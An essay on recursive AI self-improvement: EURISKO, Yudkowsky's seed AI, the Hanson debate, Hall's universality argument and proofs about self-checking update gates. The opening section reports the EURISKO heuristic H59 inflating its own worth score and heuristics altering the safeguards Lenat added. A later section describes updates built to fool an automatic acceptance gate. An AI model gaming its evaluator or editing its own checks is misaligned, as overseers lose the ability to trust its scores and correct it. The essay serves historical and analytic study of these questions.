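EURISKO's heuristics could change almost anything in the program, including their own scores. H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, soon had a Worth score of 999. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had trouble preventing such changes because the heuristics could also change any safeguard he added, so he eventually put a small part of the program off limits to them. Another heuristic called for deleting every machine-created heuristic, and was itself one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

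H59 exploited a loophole, much as the fleets did. Finding loopholes was useful in Traveller because they won battles, but loopholes in EURISKO's own scoring system made the scores worthless. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes EURISKO as an early step towards a program that extends its own evaluator, and heuristics like H59 as parasites on the standard EURISKO used to judge them. Lenat protected the scoring by preventing EURISKO from changing part of it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that today's AI agents still lack a reliable internal evaluator.

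Simulators also limited what EURISKO could discover. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), Lenat gives the example of a program that learns physics from a simulator built on Newton's laws. It might rediscover those laws or find another way to state them, but it could never discover relativity, because the simulator has no relativistic effects.

EURISKO did worst at improving the procedure that ran its own search. Lenat had stored this procedure as frames so that EURISKO could change it, but he reported that letting it do so "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. In the chip project, another of EURISKO's changes to its own code broke a check on the edges of a design, so the program treated the two ends as joined with a half twist. It then reported a new memory circuit that worked only on a Möbius strip.

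The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls EURISKO one of the first recursively self-improving systems. This is true in a loose sense, since some of its heuristics helped it find others. It's much less clear that each gain made the next one easier, and Lenat repeatedly intervened to fix the representation, the scoring and the bad heuristics. He also never ran EURISKO long enough to exhaust what it could find. He moved on to Cyc because he had decided that programs like EURISKO contained too little knowledge.

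### The argument over why AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna complained in *AM* (1984) that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. They saw this as part of a wider problem in AI, where researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others little to build on.

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with "Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work". They argued that AM owed much of its success to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics, as Lenat had already suggested in 1983. This was a significant concession, because Lenat had described heuristics as AM's source of power and was now giving much of the credit to a language other people had designed. But it also gave Ritchie and Hanna the kind of explanation they wanted, a specific claim about why the program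 worked that other people could test.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase was more generous, and thought it unusual in AI for a researcher to go back to a program's failures as Lenat had. But Lenat mostly looked for explanations while building the next program. He could have learned more by rerunning AM with a less convenient language, or with one group of heuristics removed at a time.

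Haase's own explanation was that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use the concepts it produces as raw material for the next ones, which he called closing the cycle. CANONIZE, the heuristic that gave AM its numbers, did not meet this condition. It could recognise only a few simple, predetermined relationships between lists, and the strings of Ts it produced had no structure left for it to work on. AM therefore used CANONIZE only once. That use led to what was probably AM's most important discovery, so the heuristic produced a large gain in the first round and none in later rounds.

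For CYRANO, Haase designed a replacement that turned each group of same-sized lists into a full concept, which the program could then group again. That should have let the cycle continue, but by 1987 CYRANO had not got far enough to show whether it would.

### The recovered source code

For forty years, hardly anyone could check Lenat's account against the programs themselves. He kept EURISKO's code private, and late in life he said he had no copies of either program. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat died, a programmer known as White_Flame was rereading Lenat's thesis, in which Lenat had listed AM's file names and invited readers to "steal AM". In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching for those names and finding AM, EURISKO and Traveller files in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford computer files. The archive had kept them behind a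 password while Lenat was alive. Another programmer soon had EURISKO running on a revived version of its original Lisp system "with almost no changes".

EURISKO's code survives and runs, but that doesn't show how much of its success came from Lenat's guidance. Lenat made corrections during the original runs, which took more than a thousand hours on Xerox machines, and the Stanford files may not match the version that won the contests.

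*Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes a similar revival of the Logic Theorist, a program from the 1950s that proved theorems in logic. The revival showed that the version published in 1956 could find the steps of a proof and recognise that it had one, but could not put the proof together and print it. Nobody seems to have published a study like this of AM or EURISKO. One experiment would be to run AM without anyone naming its concepts or steering its agenda, and see whether it still reaches the primes. Another would be to let EURISKO design Traveller fleets without the morning corrections, which would test Lenat's 60/40 estimate.

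## The seed AI proposal and its early critics

Yudkowsky called EURISKO "the best existing example of a seed AI" in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), and he wanted to build a better one. It would be "initially dumber than human" and improve itself until it passed human level. He had already spent a year arguing online about whether this could work, and over the next few years he became much more cautious about how soon self-improvement would start to help.

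### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky's early argument, in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), relates an AI's intelligence to its power and efficiency. Power is the computing power the AI has, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of that power. Increasing either makes the AI smarter, and a smarter AI can do more to optimize its own code, which raises its efficiency further. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run because better chips take months to arrive, so any fast self-improvement has to come from efficiency.

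The simplest formula that fits Yudkowsky's account is intelligence = power × efficiency, though he gave none himself. Suppose an AI has 100 units of power and an efficiency of 0.2, so its intelligence is 20 on a scale where human level is 100. Its programmers raise its efficiency to 0.3, which raises its intelligence to 30. If each extra point of intelligence lets the AI find another 0.006 of efficiency, the 10 new points yield 0.06, which is worth 6 more points, and those 6 lead to another 3.6. Each gain is 0.6 times the previous one, so the AI's intelligence levels off at 20 + 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 45.

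With 200 units of power, the same AI does far better. The programmers' improvement takes it from 40 to 60. Those 20 new points raise efficiency by 0.12, which now adds 24 points, and the next round adds 28.8. After two rounds of improving itself, the AI is at almost 113. Under this formula, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous one is the power multiplied by the efficiency that each new point of intelligence adds, so doubling the hardware doubled the ratio from 0.6 to 1.2. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thought raw power might matter as much as all the details of the design, and that an AI with the wrong level of power could stall at almost any point.

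Yudkowsky called the point where the process sustains itself the Transcend Point. He didn't expect an AI to reach it smoothly, because the efficiency gained from new intelligence can fall to almost nothing once the AI has made all the improvements it can see. If the 0.006 in the example fell to 0.001, the AI would need 1,000 units of power to keep going. It could also try to get past the stall by thinking more slowly and searching more deeply, but he doubted this would be enough if the problem lay in the AI's basic design.

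In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky predicted "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only when people changed the code or added hardware. He reasoned that each gain either is enough to sustain the next or isn't, so progress should be either easy or very hard. The model doesn't quite support this, because at a gain per round of 1.02 the process sustains itself, but the steps take about 35 rounds to double in size. Sharp snaps require the gain to jump well past one, and he had no measurements to show that it would.

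### The architecture bottleneck

Yudkowsky expected the AI to stall when it had run out of simple optimizations but did not yet understand its own architecture well enough to give itself a new ability. A program can speed up a piece of code without knowing what the code is for, but to add an ability it has to understand how its parts work together to produce intelligent behaviour.

Yudkowsky's precedent was EURISKO, which relied on Lenat to program it for each new field. He guessed that an AI that got past this bottleneck would go "all the way", stalling below human level and then quickly passing it. But he said he did not hold strongly to the claim that this would be the last bottleneck, and that a shortage of computing power might stop the AI again before it reached human level.

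The model doesn't cover how an AI that can't understand its own architecture comes to understand it. In 1998 Yudkowsky answered that people would do most of the work. He expected "a long period while we add more computers and fiddle continuously with the code," which is direct construction, at least up to the bottleneck.

### The chicken-and-egg limit

By 2002 Yudkowsky was giving this human work much more attention. Most of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he wrote that year and published in a 2007 collection, is about how to design a general mind in the first place. He thought intelligence came from many specialised, interdependent parts rather than a single principle. Only Part III deals with seed AI, and it assumes people have already had some success in building such a mind.

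Part III describes a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI's intelligence to help build the AI. Until the parts work together, there is no general intelligence to use, and even then there is very little. A weak AI has trouble understanding complicated systems, including its own program, so at first it can work only on small pieces of itself, and its programmers must supply a simple measure of success for each piece. It might, for instance, make its memory faster, because speed is easy to measure, but it would have no good way to tell whether a completely different kind of memory would make it think better.

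This makes people the evaluators while the AI is weakest. That seems sensible after EURISKO, in which heuristics raised their own scores. But it limits how much work the AI can save, because people have to find the parts worth improving and decide what counts as better.

*Milestones for GISAI* (2001), another of Yudkowsky's mailing-list messages, shows how much he expected people to do first. The programmers would get each part working alone, then get all the parts to produce one preplanned thought together. They would write concepts such as "three billiard balls", "three" and "number" by hand, then delete some of them and see whether the AI could re-form them itself. He guessed that it might be possible to teach the AI tic-tac-toe once it was well into this list of milestones.

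Heuristics like EURISKO's would improve one another in the background throughout, but Yudkowsky classed this as "unintelligent self-modification". In the next stage, the AI would use its general intelligence to redesign itself, and eventually rewrite itself in machine code. After that, the work would look "more like teaching and less like programming", much as Turing had hoped. Yudkowsky thought the AI would probably stop needing significant human help well before it matched a human, though he advised planning on the assumption that even humanlike intelligence would take a lot of work.

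*Levels of Organization* says more bluntly that, early on, improvement by the programmers and the AI would probably be a process "entirely dominated by the human programmers", and that nobody could rely on an unintelligent core to improve itself. It calls recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI." The inventor of the term "seed AI" thus rejected the most tempting version of the bootstrap route, in which people write a small, simple program and wait for it to become intelligent.

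### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky attributed the slow start partly to how little of itself the AI has worked on. Once the AI improves one of its own parts, it is partly responsible for how good that part is. If it later becomes smarter, through its own work or its programmers', it can improve the part again. But while it has worked on only a few small parts, these repeat improvements will be small compared with what the programmers are doing, so in terms of the earlier model, the gain per round starts low.

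He also distinguished between weakly and strongly self-improving processes, which people tend to confuse. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver that stays roughly constant works on a growing stock of material. His main example is human culture, in which each piece of knowledge makes more knowledge easier to get, but human brains have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. If Cyc had learned to read, it would mostly have fit this category too, because new facts would have helped it learn more facts while people still supplied its methods of reasoning. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains make the improver more intelligent.

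Yudkowsky warned against assuming that strong self-improvement must be faster in its early stages. Culture grew exponentially because human intelligence was already powerful when it started. A seed AI starts with a very weak improver, so the history of culture doesn't set a minimum speed for its early progress or, he argued, a maximum speed for its later progress.

### From compiler to colleague

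Yudkowsky described four aspects of a seed AI's development and divided each into stages. An AI could be further along in one than in another.

The first aspect is how well the AI understands code. At the lowest level, it can change a program only in ways that leave the method the same, as an optimizing compiler does. At the second, it understands what code is for, so it can recognize that two ways of storing a list do the same job. Yudkowsky thought this was beyond the AI of 2002, at least on its own, but today's coding models do it routinely. At the third, the AI can connect simple measures of usefulness to particular methods, so it can invent and test new ones. At the highest, it can trace how its source code produces its intelligence and add a new process that contributes to the whole. He cautioned that being able to invent something doesn't mean the invention is any good.

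Yudkowsky also described stages in an AI's ability to improve itself. The simplest AI applies a fixed set of routines until they have nothing left to improve. A better one searches for improvements, but it needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains, and it can find only limited kinds of improvement. EURISKO seems to fit here, since most of its successful new heuristics used old actions under new conditions. A more advanced AI can nearly always see further improvements, but only its programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds. In the last stage, the AI's own improvements sometimes make it smart enough to see new kinds.

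The AI's share of the work grows in stages. At first, the AI is no more use to a programmer than an ordinary compiler. Later it improves a few of its own parts, which is a useful sign of progress but doesn't speed up the project much. It may then take over a large share of the programming while overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the last stage, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are just better at it or have more time.

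Yudkowsky's scheme includes a stage where an AI does much of the programming but little of the creative work, which fairly describes Claude's role at Anthropic in May 2026. The scheme is useful here because it separates how much work an AI does from how much the project depends on it for new ideas.

Yudkowsky used three levels for overall intelligence. Tool-level AI does what its programmers specify, or learns one subject by a method they chose. Prehuman AI is a working mind of sorts, but its abilities don't amount to a significant part of human intelligence. Infrahuman AI thinks in broadly the way people do, but much less well, and a person talking to it would recognise it as a mind. Yudkowsky wrote that a supposed AI would never get past the compiler stage unless it started with a good deal of intelligence.

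### What a weak AI would have in its favour

Yudkowsky still thought an AI could begin to outdo its programmers before it reached human level, because computers have advantages that brains lack. One is serial speed, which is how fast a machine can do steps one after another. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips in 2002 could already do billions of steps a second. An AI could use this speed to do simple, routine thinking much faster than a person.

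Another advantage is patience. An optimizing compiler may do worse than a skilled programmer on a short piece of code, but it will go over every line of a huge program, which would bore a programmer. For most code, this thoroughness matters more than skill. Yudkowsky hoped an AI could apply the same effort to larger questions of design.

He suggested giving the AI a built-in sense for code. People have a large part of the brain devoted to vision but nothing comparable for programs, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to place each dot by abstract reasoning. An AI with the equivalent of a visual cortex for code might see how a program works as directly as a person sees a chair. It could then program better than any human while being less intelligent overall.

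An AI could also inspect its own thinking in more detail and add new hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the prefrontal part of the brain grew sixfold, relative to other primates, over about five million years of human evolution. At one doubling every eighteen months, computing power would grow sixfold in 3.9 years.

Some of these advantages would help a weak AI more than others. Speed and patience let it make more of the improvements it already understands, but a compiler has both and never becomes a better designer. More hardware helps only if the AI can turn it into intelligence. A sense for code would address the architecture bottleneck directly, but the programmers would first have to work out how to build one, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on them succeeding. Language models later became strong programmers in a different way, by learning from code that people had written.

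### Max More's doubt

*Singularity Analysis* was partly a reply to the philosopher Max More, who had "no doubt" that AI would eventually reach human level but doubted that it would then immediately become vastly superhuman. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and said several times that More could be right.

He even gave More an extra argument. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence. That could be a coincidence, but it could also mean that any mind would hit a bottleneck at that level. If so, a self-improving AI might well stop there too.

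Yudkowsky answered that human brains don't design themselves. Genes set up a process that wires the brain, and a person's intelligence plays no part in writing those genes. The human level therefore shows how far natural selection has got, and it isn't evidence about where a mind that redesigns itself would stop. He also thought that a human-level AI must already have passed the architecture bottleneck, and that its speed would make it a much better programmer than the people who built it.

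Hardware could still hold back a first AI. If a crude one needed a hundred times a brain's computing power to reach human level, making it as efficient as a brain would free 99% of that power. But if the first AI reached human level on a tenth of a brain's power, it might have no spare power and no easy efficiency gains left. Yudkowsky thought it could then stay at human level for up to ten years, until better computers arrived.

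His point about brains is a good answer to the argument from human intelligence, but it doesn't explain how a weaker system would reach human level. More had assumed that some system would. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about this, since he expected the main bottleneck to come before human level.

### Hanson's case for many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson joined the same mailing-list discussion in September 1998. He thought the best guide to a self-improving AI was the long history of people improving themselves and their societies, and he took three lessons from it. People get better at making improvements, but they also make the easy ones first, and the two effects offset each other. The whole economy improves together, so no single person or group does it alone. And most growth comes from many small improvements. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big,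 easy improvements.

Yudkowsky replied that the comparison didn't hold because no process in nature had ever improved itself in this way. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he expressed self-improvement as y′ = P(y), meaning that the speed of an AI's progress depends on the level it has reached. He argued that something else, such as evolution or technology, had always set the speed in human history. But he also said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow this equation, which he used only to show why other people's analogies failed. His positive case rested on his own unbuilt design: "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

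Hanson proposed a test for the claim that AI advances through a few big insights. If the claim were true, someone could write all the insights on one page, and anybody who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky responded by summarising five successful AI projects in about a sentence each. For EURISKO, he wrote that heuristics that apply to any field can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. He added that general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand.

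EURISKO is a poor example for Yudkowsky's side, because that insight produced little until Lenat and his colleagues had spent years reworking the heuristics. The idea mattered, but so did a lot of detailed work that wouldn't fit in a one-page summary. Hanson also pointed out that Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that progress now depended on collecting knowledge. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong," and noted that Cyc had failed all its major goals. He was right about Cyc, but its failure shows only that one way of collecting knowledge didn't work.

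The two men had a longer debate on a blog in 2008, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson argued that a capable AI would need a huge amount of content, meaning knowledge and specialised methods, and that many different projects would produce and trade it. On this view, a weak AI working alone is at a disadvantage because it has to match the combined progress of everyone else. If it does start to advance quickly, that will probably be because it is using what others have made.

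Yudkowsky thought the right architecture mattered more than content, because an AI with the right architecture could acquire the content itself. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes Yudkowsky's phrase for this scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has a few deep insights, works on them in isolation, and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that chimpanzees have mostly the same brain architecture as people, yet there is no branch of science in which they outperform people by knowing more of the relevant facts.

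The chimpanzee comparison suggests that content is of little use to a system below some level of ability, but it doesn't show that architecture is enough. A person who grew up without access to other people's knowledge wouldn't do any science either, and humans took tens of thousands of years to build up what a modern scientist learns at school.

Garfinkel thinks developments since then have mostly supported Hanson, because progress has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power, and Yudkowsky had expected a small team to need little of either. He adds that Hanson didn't expect anything like today's neural networks. Yudkowsky disagrees, and has said that the people caught off guard by GPT-3 and by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, were those who had accepted Hanson's arguments. He has a point about generality, since a single design turned out to work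 for a wide range of tasks without thousands of hand-made parts. But Hanson was closer to right about weak early systems, because AIs became capable by being given a vast amount of human-made content, and very little by rewriting their own code.

### The 2001 forecast

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a seed AI. The institute published an estimate, which Garfinkel quotes, that its final AI would pass human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It called this only a guess and said the timing depended heavily on funding.

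Yudkowsky sounded more confident on a mailing list that January. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), he answered a reader who recalled that Yudkowsky's date had been 2035, then 2025. He kept 2020 as the end of the range but wrote that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" past the expected time. His main reason was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He argued that the brain needs so many neurons working at once mainly because each one is so slow.

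The forecast was wrong. The institute never built a seed AI, and 2010 and 2020 both passed without anyone else building one that improved itself to human level. The institute's researchers had started a programming language, Flare, for the project, and by 2005 Yudkowsky had replaced the theory in *Levels of Organization* with a newer one, but Garfinkel finds little sign that any of this work was useful to later AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry was eventually marked as needing an update because it still described the institute as trying to build one.

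Yudkowsky has since disowned his early writing, telling readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel objects that when Yudkowsky discusses his early mistakes, he mostly means his failure to see how dangerous AI could be, and says little about his bad forecasts.

He did return to them briefly in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he describes his younger self as "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". He argues that people can sometimes predict that a technology will arrive, but can almost never predict when until it is about two years away. He also objects to anyone using his early failure as proof that nobody could do better.

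The institute's failure is weak evidence about self-improvement. Yudkowsky himself held that a seed AI needs a working general mind before its intelligence can help improve it, and the institute never built one. The failure is stronger evidence about the direct part of the plan, in which a few people were to design that mind by hand.

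## Hall's argument: is there a minimum level for open-ended self-improvement?

Yudkowsky came to think that a seed AI needs a working general mind before it can do much to improve itself, but he never worked out how good that mind would have to be. J. Storrs Hall, an American researcher in AI and nanotechnology, took up this question in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He concluded that a machine can probably improve itself without limit, but only if it starts at about the level of a research scientist and is part of a community.

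### The bootstrap fallacy and universality

By 2007 researchers had spent decades building programs that were supposed to learn and improve themselves, but the programs kept getting stuck at a low level. Critics called the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed with them about many of these programs, but he questioned whether it followed that every possible program would get stuck too.

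Hall compared learning with computing. A pocket calculator does a fixed set of operations, but a machine with a few basic abilities can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability from which a system can improve itself without limit. He called this universality.

Open-ended self-improvement takes more than the ability to build one's equal. If people built an AI exactly as intelligent as they are, it could build another at the same level, and that one another, without any of them being better than the first. In Chalmers's notation, G(x) is the ability of a system x, and G′(x) is the highest ability of any system that x could create. If x can build its equal but nothing better, G′(x) = G(x). For unlimited improvement, G′(x) has to exceed G(x) in every generation, and the gains must not shrink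 so fast that their total levels off.

Hall also distinguished universality from speed. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on equally expensive hardware would run 1,000 times as fast, reading a book in a second and taking a college course in ten minutes. It would get far more done, but it still couldn't understand an idea that the slow version could never understand.

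### Three reasons to expect a ceiling

Many animals learn, and some teach their young, but chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI however long they try. People may have a ceiling too, only a higher one. Children learn language quickly, but that phase ends, and nobody's intelligence grows faster and faster throughout life.

This is weaker evidence against universality than it looks, because chimpanzees should have a ceiling if universality starts somewhere above them. Yudkowsky's reply to More also applies, since neither animals nor people redesign their own brains.

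Hall's argument from experience is that AI researchers had tried for half a century to build self-improving systems and failed. Self-improvement was one of the seven topics in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Hall found that later systems fell into two groups. Those that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones gained new abilities only when someone programmed them in. AM and EURISKO came closest to the goal, but they also stopped making progress.

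All these programs were weak, so they provide little evidence about stronger ones. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They had three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model solve logic puzzles and judge their own answers, then trained each model to prefer the answers it had judged correct. For comparison, they repeated the training with answers marked against the true solutions. The table shows each model's accuracy on the puzzles and its size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

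| Model size | Before training | After marking its own answers | After marking with the true solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The smallest model could learn from correct marking but gained almost nothing from its own, so its main problem was poor marking. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its own marking helps more than it harms. This is a kind of minimum level, but the evidence comes from a few models and one kind of puzzle, and other researchers have got models of 1.5 billion parameters to improve in similar ways. STOP, an experiment in which language models rewrote the program that was calling them, is a more direct test of whether self-improvement has a minimum level.

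The 4-billion-parameter model was above the minimum, but its gains shrank quickly. Over three rounds of self-marking, its best accuracy rose by 9.7 points, then 2.6, then 0.8. Each gain was about 0.3 times the previous one, and at that rate accuracy would level off near 45%. When the team followed the first self-marked round with one that used the true solutions, accuracy rose to 53.2%. Self-marking also barely changed how often the model found the right answer at least once in 32 tries, so the model mostly became more reliable at giving answers it could already find.

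Hall's remaining argument against universality concerns inductive bias, a learner's preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The next number after 2, 4, 8 could be 16 if each number doubles, or 14 if the gaps grow by two. A learner with a strong preference needs only a few examples but does badly when the preference is wrong, while one with hardly any preference needs too many examples to be useful. So any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

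The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had much the same argument in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and today's large AI models can, in principle, learn anything a computer could compute, "given enough time and memory (and data)".

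That condition matters because a program that tries every possible explanation in turn could also learn anything, but would take far too long to finish. Hall answers that people acquire many of their biases through experience, and that a community can try out many different ones. One person may be stuck with a bad assumption while a rival has a better one. A bias still limits a learner, but less so if the learner can change it or has colleagues who don't share it.

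### Arguments for universality

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, devised a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It will eventually pick up any pattern that a computer could generate. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations, and he took this to rule out any theorem that learning must stop at a fixed level. Solomonoff's result suggests that learning has no ceiling in principle, but it doesn't show how a weak learner would find a faster method than checking every program, and each extra binary digit of program length doubles the number to check.

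Hall argues by analogy with biology. Cells copy themselves, though someone judging from factories, none of which can build a complete copy of itself, might have concluded that self-reproduction was impossible. John von Neumann thought there was a critical level of complexity below which machines could make only simpler machines and above which they could make more complex ones. Hall imagined a mind that adds to its own software as a young reptile grows by eating. The analogy is a good reply to the claim that a machine can't make something as complex as itself. It doesn't show that a machine can design something better, because cells improve through mutation and natural selection, not by design.

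More complex organisms offer more possible changes to search through, so Hall thought natural selection should have stalled at single-celled life, much as AM stalled in mathematics. Because it didn't, he concluded that something about the way genes represent organisms must keep useful changes easy to find. This fits the history of EURISKO, which started finding good heuristics only after Lenat changed how it stored them. But Hall could not identify the feature responsible, and natural selection had far more time and far more trials than any AI project.

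Hall also thought the gap between people and their nearest relatives was too big to be a matter of degree. By his figures, the world has about 100,000 chimpanzees, and about that many humans are born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. Hall's explanation was that modern humans had a general, unlimited learning ability that Neanderthals lacked.

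A small difference could have had the same effect. Technology stands still if each generation forgets about as much as it discovers, but knowledge builds up for as long as each generation forgets slightly less than that. People may therefore have crossed a threshold in passing on knowledge even if no individual can learn without limit.

Hall found the argument based on the scientific community the most compelling. A single scientist has a limited memory, gets old and often clings to familiar theories, but science as a whole has repeatedly replaced its theories and has no obvious upper bound. If people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them, so the universal level is "the 'mere' human level after all."

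Science is the best example of open-ended learning we have, but a few centuries of progress can't show that it has no limit. It is also what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement, because scientists' brains stayed much the same. It is therefore much stronger evidence that a group of minds can keep learning than that they can keep making themselves more intelligent.

### A community of research scientists

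Hall suspected that the average person is just below universality. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and thought this agreed with the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers. The agreement is loose, since only about 0.4% of people score 140 or more on the usual scale. Hall also knew that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. He thought a community was necessary because even a brilliant person can become fixed in their thinking, and it may take a maverick, like Alfred Wegener with continental drift, to move a field forward.

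So he concluded that people would have to bring human-level AIs up to the level of research scientists, and have a community of them, before self-improvement could continue without limit. This goes further than his argument allows. At most, the history of science shows that such a community is enough, not that it is necessary. Hall himself suggested that evolution, which has no intelligence, might be a second example of universality.

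Hall's conclusion also doesn't rule out the bootstrap route to human level. He was asking what a system needs to improve forever, but on that route it only has to improve until it reaches human level.

### What happened to Hall's forecasts

Hall's least successful forecast was that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was extrapolating from the decline of automatic programming, a strong area of AI research around 1980 that had nearly disappeared by 2007. But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI could do well. Chen and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. It found faster code for multiplying matrices and better ways to schedule work in data centres, and Google used these discoveries in its own AI infrastructure. In 2025, LeCun pointed out that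 robots still couldn't do what any cat can.

Hall identified a real obstacle. He cites a colleague, Lou Steinberg, who thought that a program needs general knowledge of the world to understand a short description of the software someone wants. Language models overcame this obstacle by learning much of that knowledge from text.

This matters for the minimum level because programming is one of the main skills an AI needs to improve AI, and AI learned to program before it had the full range of human abilities. But being a research scientist takes more than programming. In a test reported by Chen and colleagues, twelve leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and were too optimistic to be reliable even as a first filter.

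Hall's hardware forecast was too optimistic as well. He expected a thousandfold speed-up in ten years, which requires speed at a given price to double every year. Doubling every two years gives a factor of only 32. He also expected AI to need a theory of the mind that programmers would then spend years turning into software, but people built language models without such a theory.

### Chalmers's extendible method

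Chalmers's account of how AI would get beyond human level requires the first human-level AI to come from an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Chalmers thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would probably all be extendible, and that a brain simulation might help people find an extendible method.

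If the first AI is built by an extendible method, Chalmers's next step follows almost by definition. The main assumption is that such a method exists and doesn't stop working just above human level. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human intelligence is at a limit, but he didn't prove it.

People could make all the further improvements themselves. If they reach human level by training a neural network, they can try a larger network or a better training method next. That could take AI from the level of an average adult to that of Hall's research scientist by direct construction alone.

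### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) collects many different reasons why self-improvement might fail. Some have little to do with reaching human level. For instance, the laws of physics limit how much any computer can do, but Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from those limits.

He also offers a short but flawed proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program that can't solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the program could solve it after all, which contradicts the assumption. The proof fails because "can't solve" changes its meaning partway through. A student who can't do calculus today may be able to do it after a course. If "can" includes everything the student could ever learn, the proof only rules out learning things the student could never learn,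 so self-improvement is still possible.

Matt Mahoney showed that a program gains little information by improving itself without outside input or randomness. Anyone who has the first version and knows the number of rounds, *n*, can reproduce version *n* by running the program. Version *n* therefore contains at most about log₂ *n* more bits of information than the first version, which is about 20 bits after a million rounds. But information in this sense is different from ability. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, yet finding those moves takes an enormous amount of computation. The limit also no longer applies once the program can learn from the outside world.

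Other obstacles concern the evaluator. Yampolskiy points out that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for systems that check their own updates. They show that an automatic gate cannot always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and rejecting everything else. For any such gate, they construct an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way.

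Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Limiting how long each test runs and how many updates the gate considers does help, but then the guarantee covers only the score on those limited tests. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise that score while real performance gets worse.

These proofs apply equally to weak and superhuman systems, so they don't set a minimum level of intelligence. They also don't rule out self-improvement. A system could use a gate that accepts only updates proven to be better. It would miss the improvements that can't be proven, but it might still reach human level if it didn't miss too many.

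Yampolskiy leaves the minimum level open. He guesses that it is about human level, but allows that a weaker system might be enough or that even a human-level one might not be. His "Munchausen obstacle" is that a system may have to be more complex than it can understand before it can improve itself. For example, a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a cleverer animal has a more complicated brain to understand.

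### A machine that can model itself

A conjecture from July 2026 is that the minimum is a system's ability to represent itself. It starts from von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which carries a blueprint of itself. A self-improving program would similarly carry a description of its own code, simulate that code for a limited number of steps, score the result and write a modified successor. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. On this view, a system without a model of itself will make changes whose effects it can't predict, and its improvements will gradually stop.

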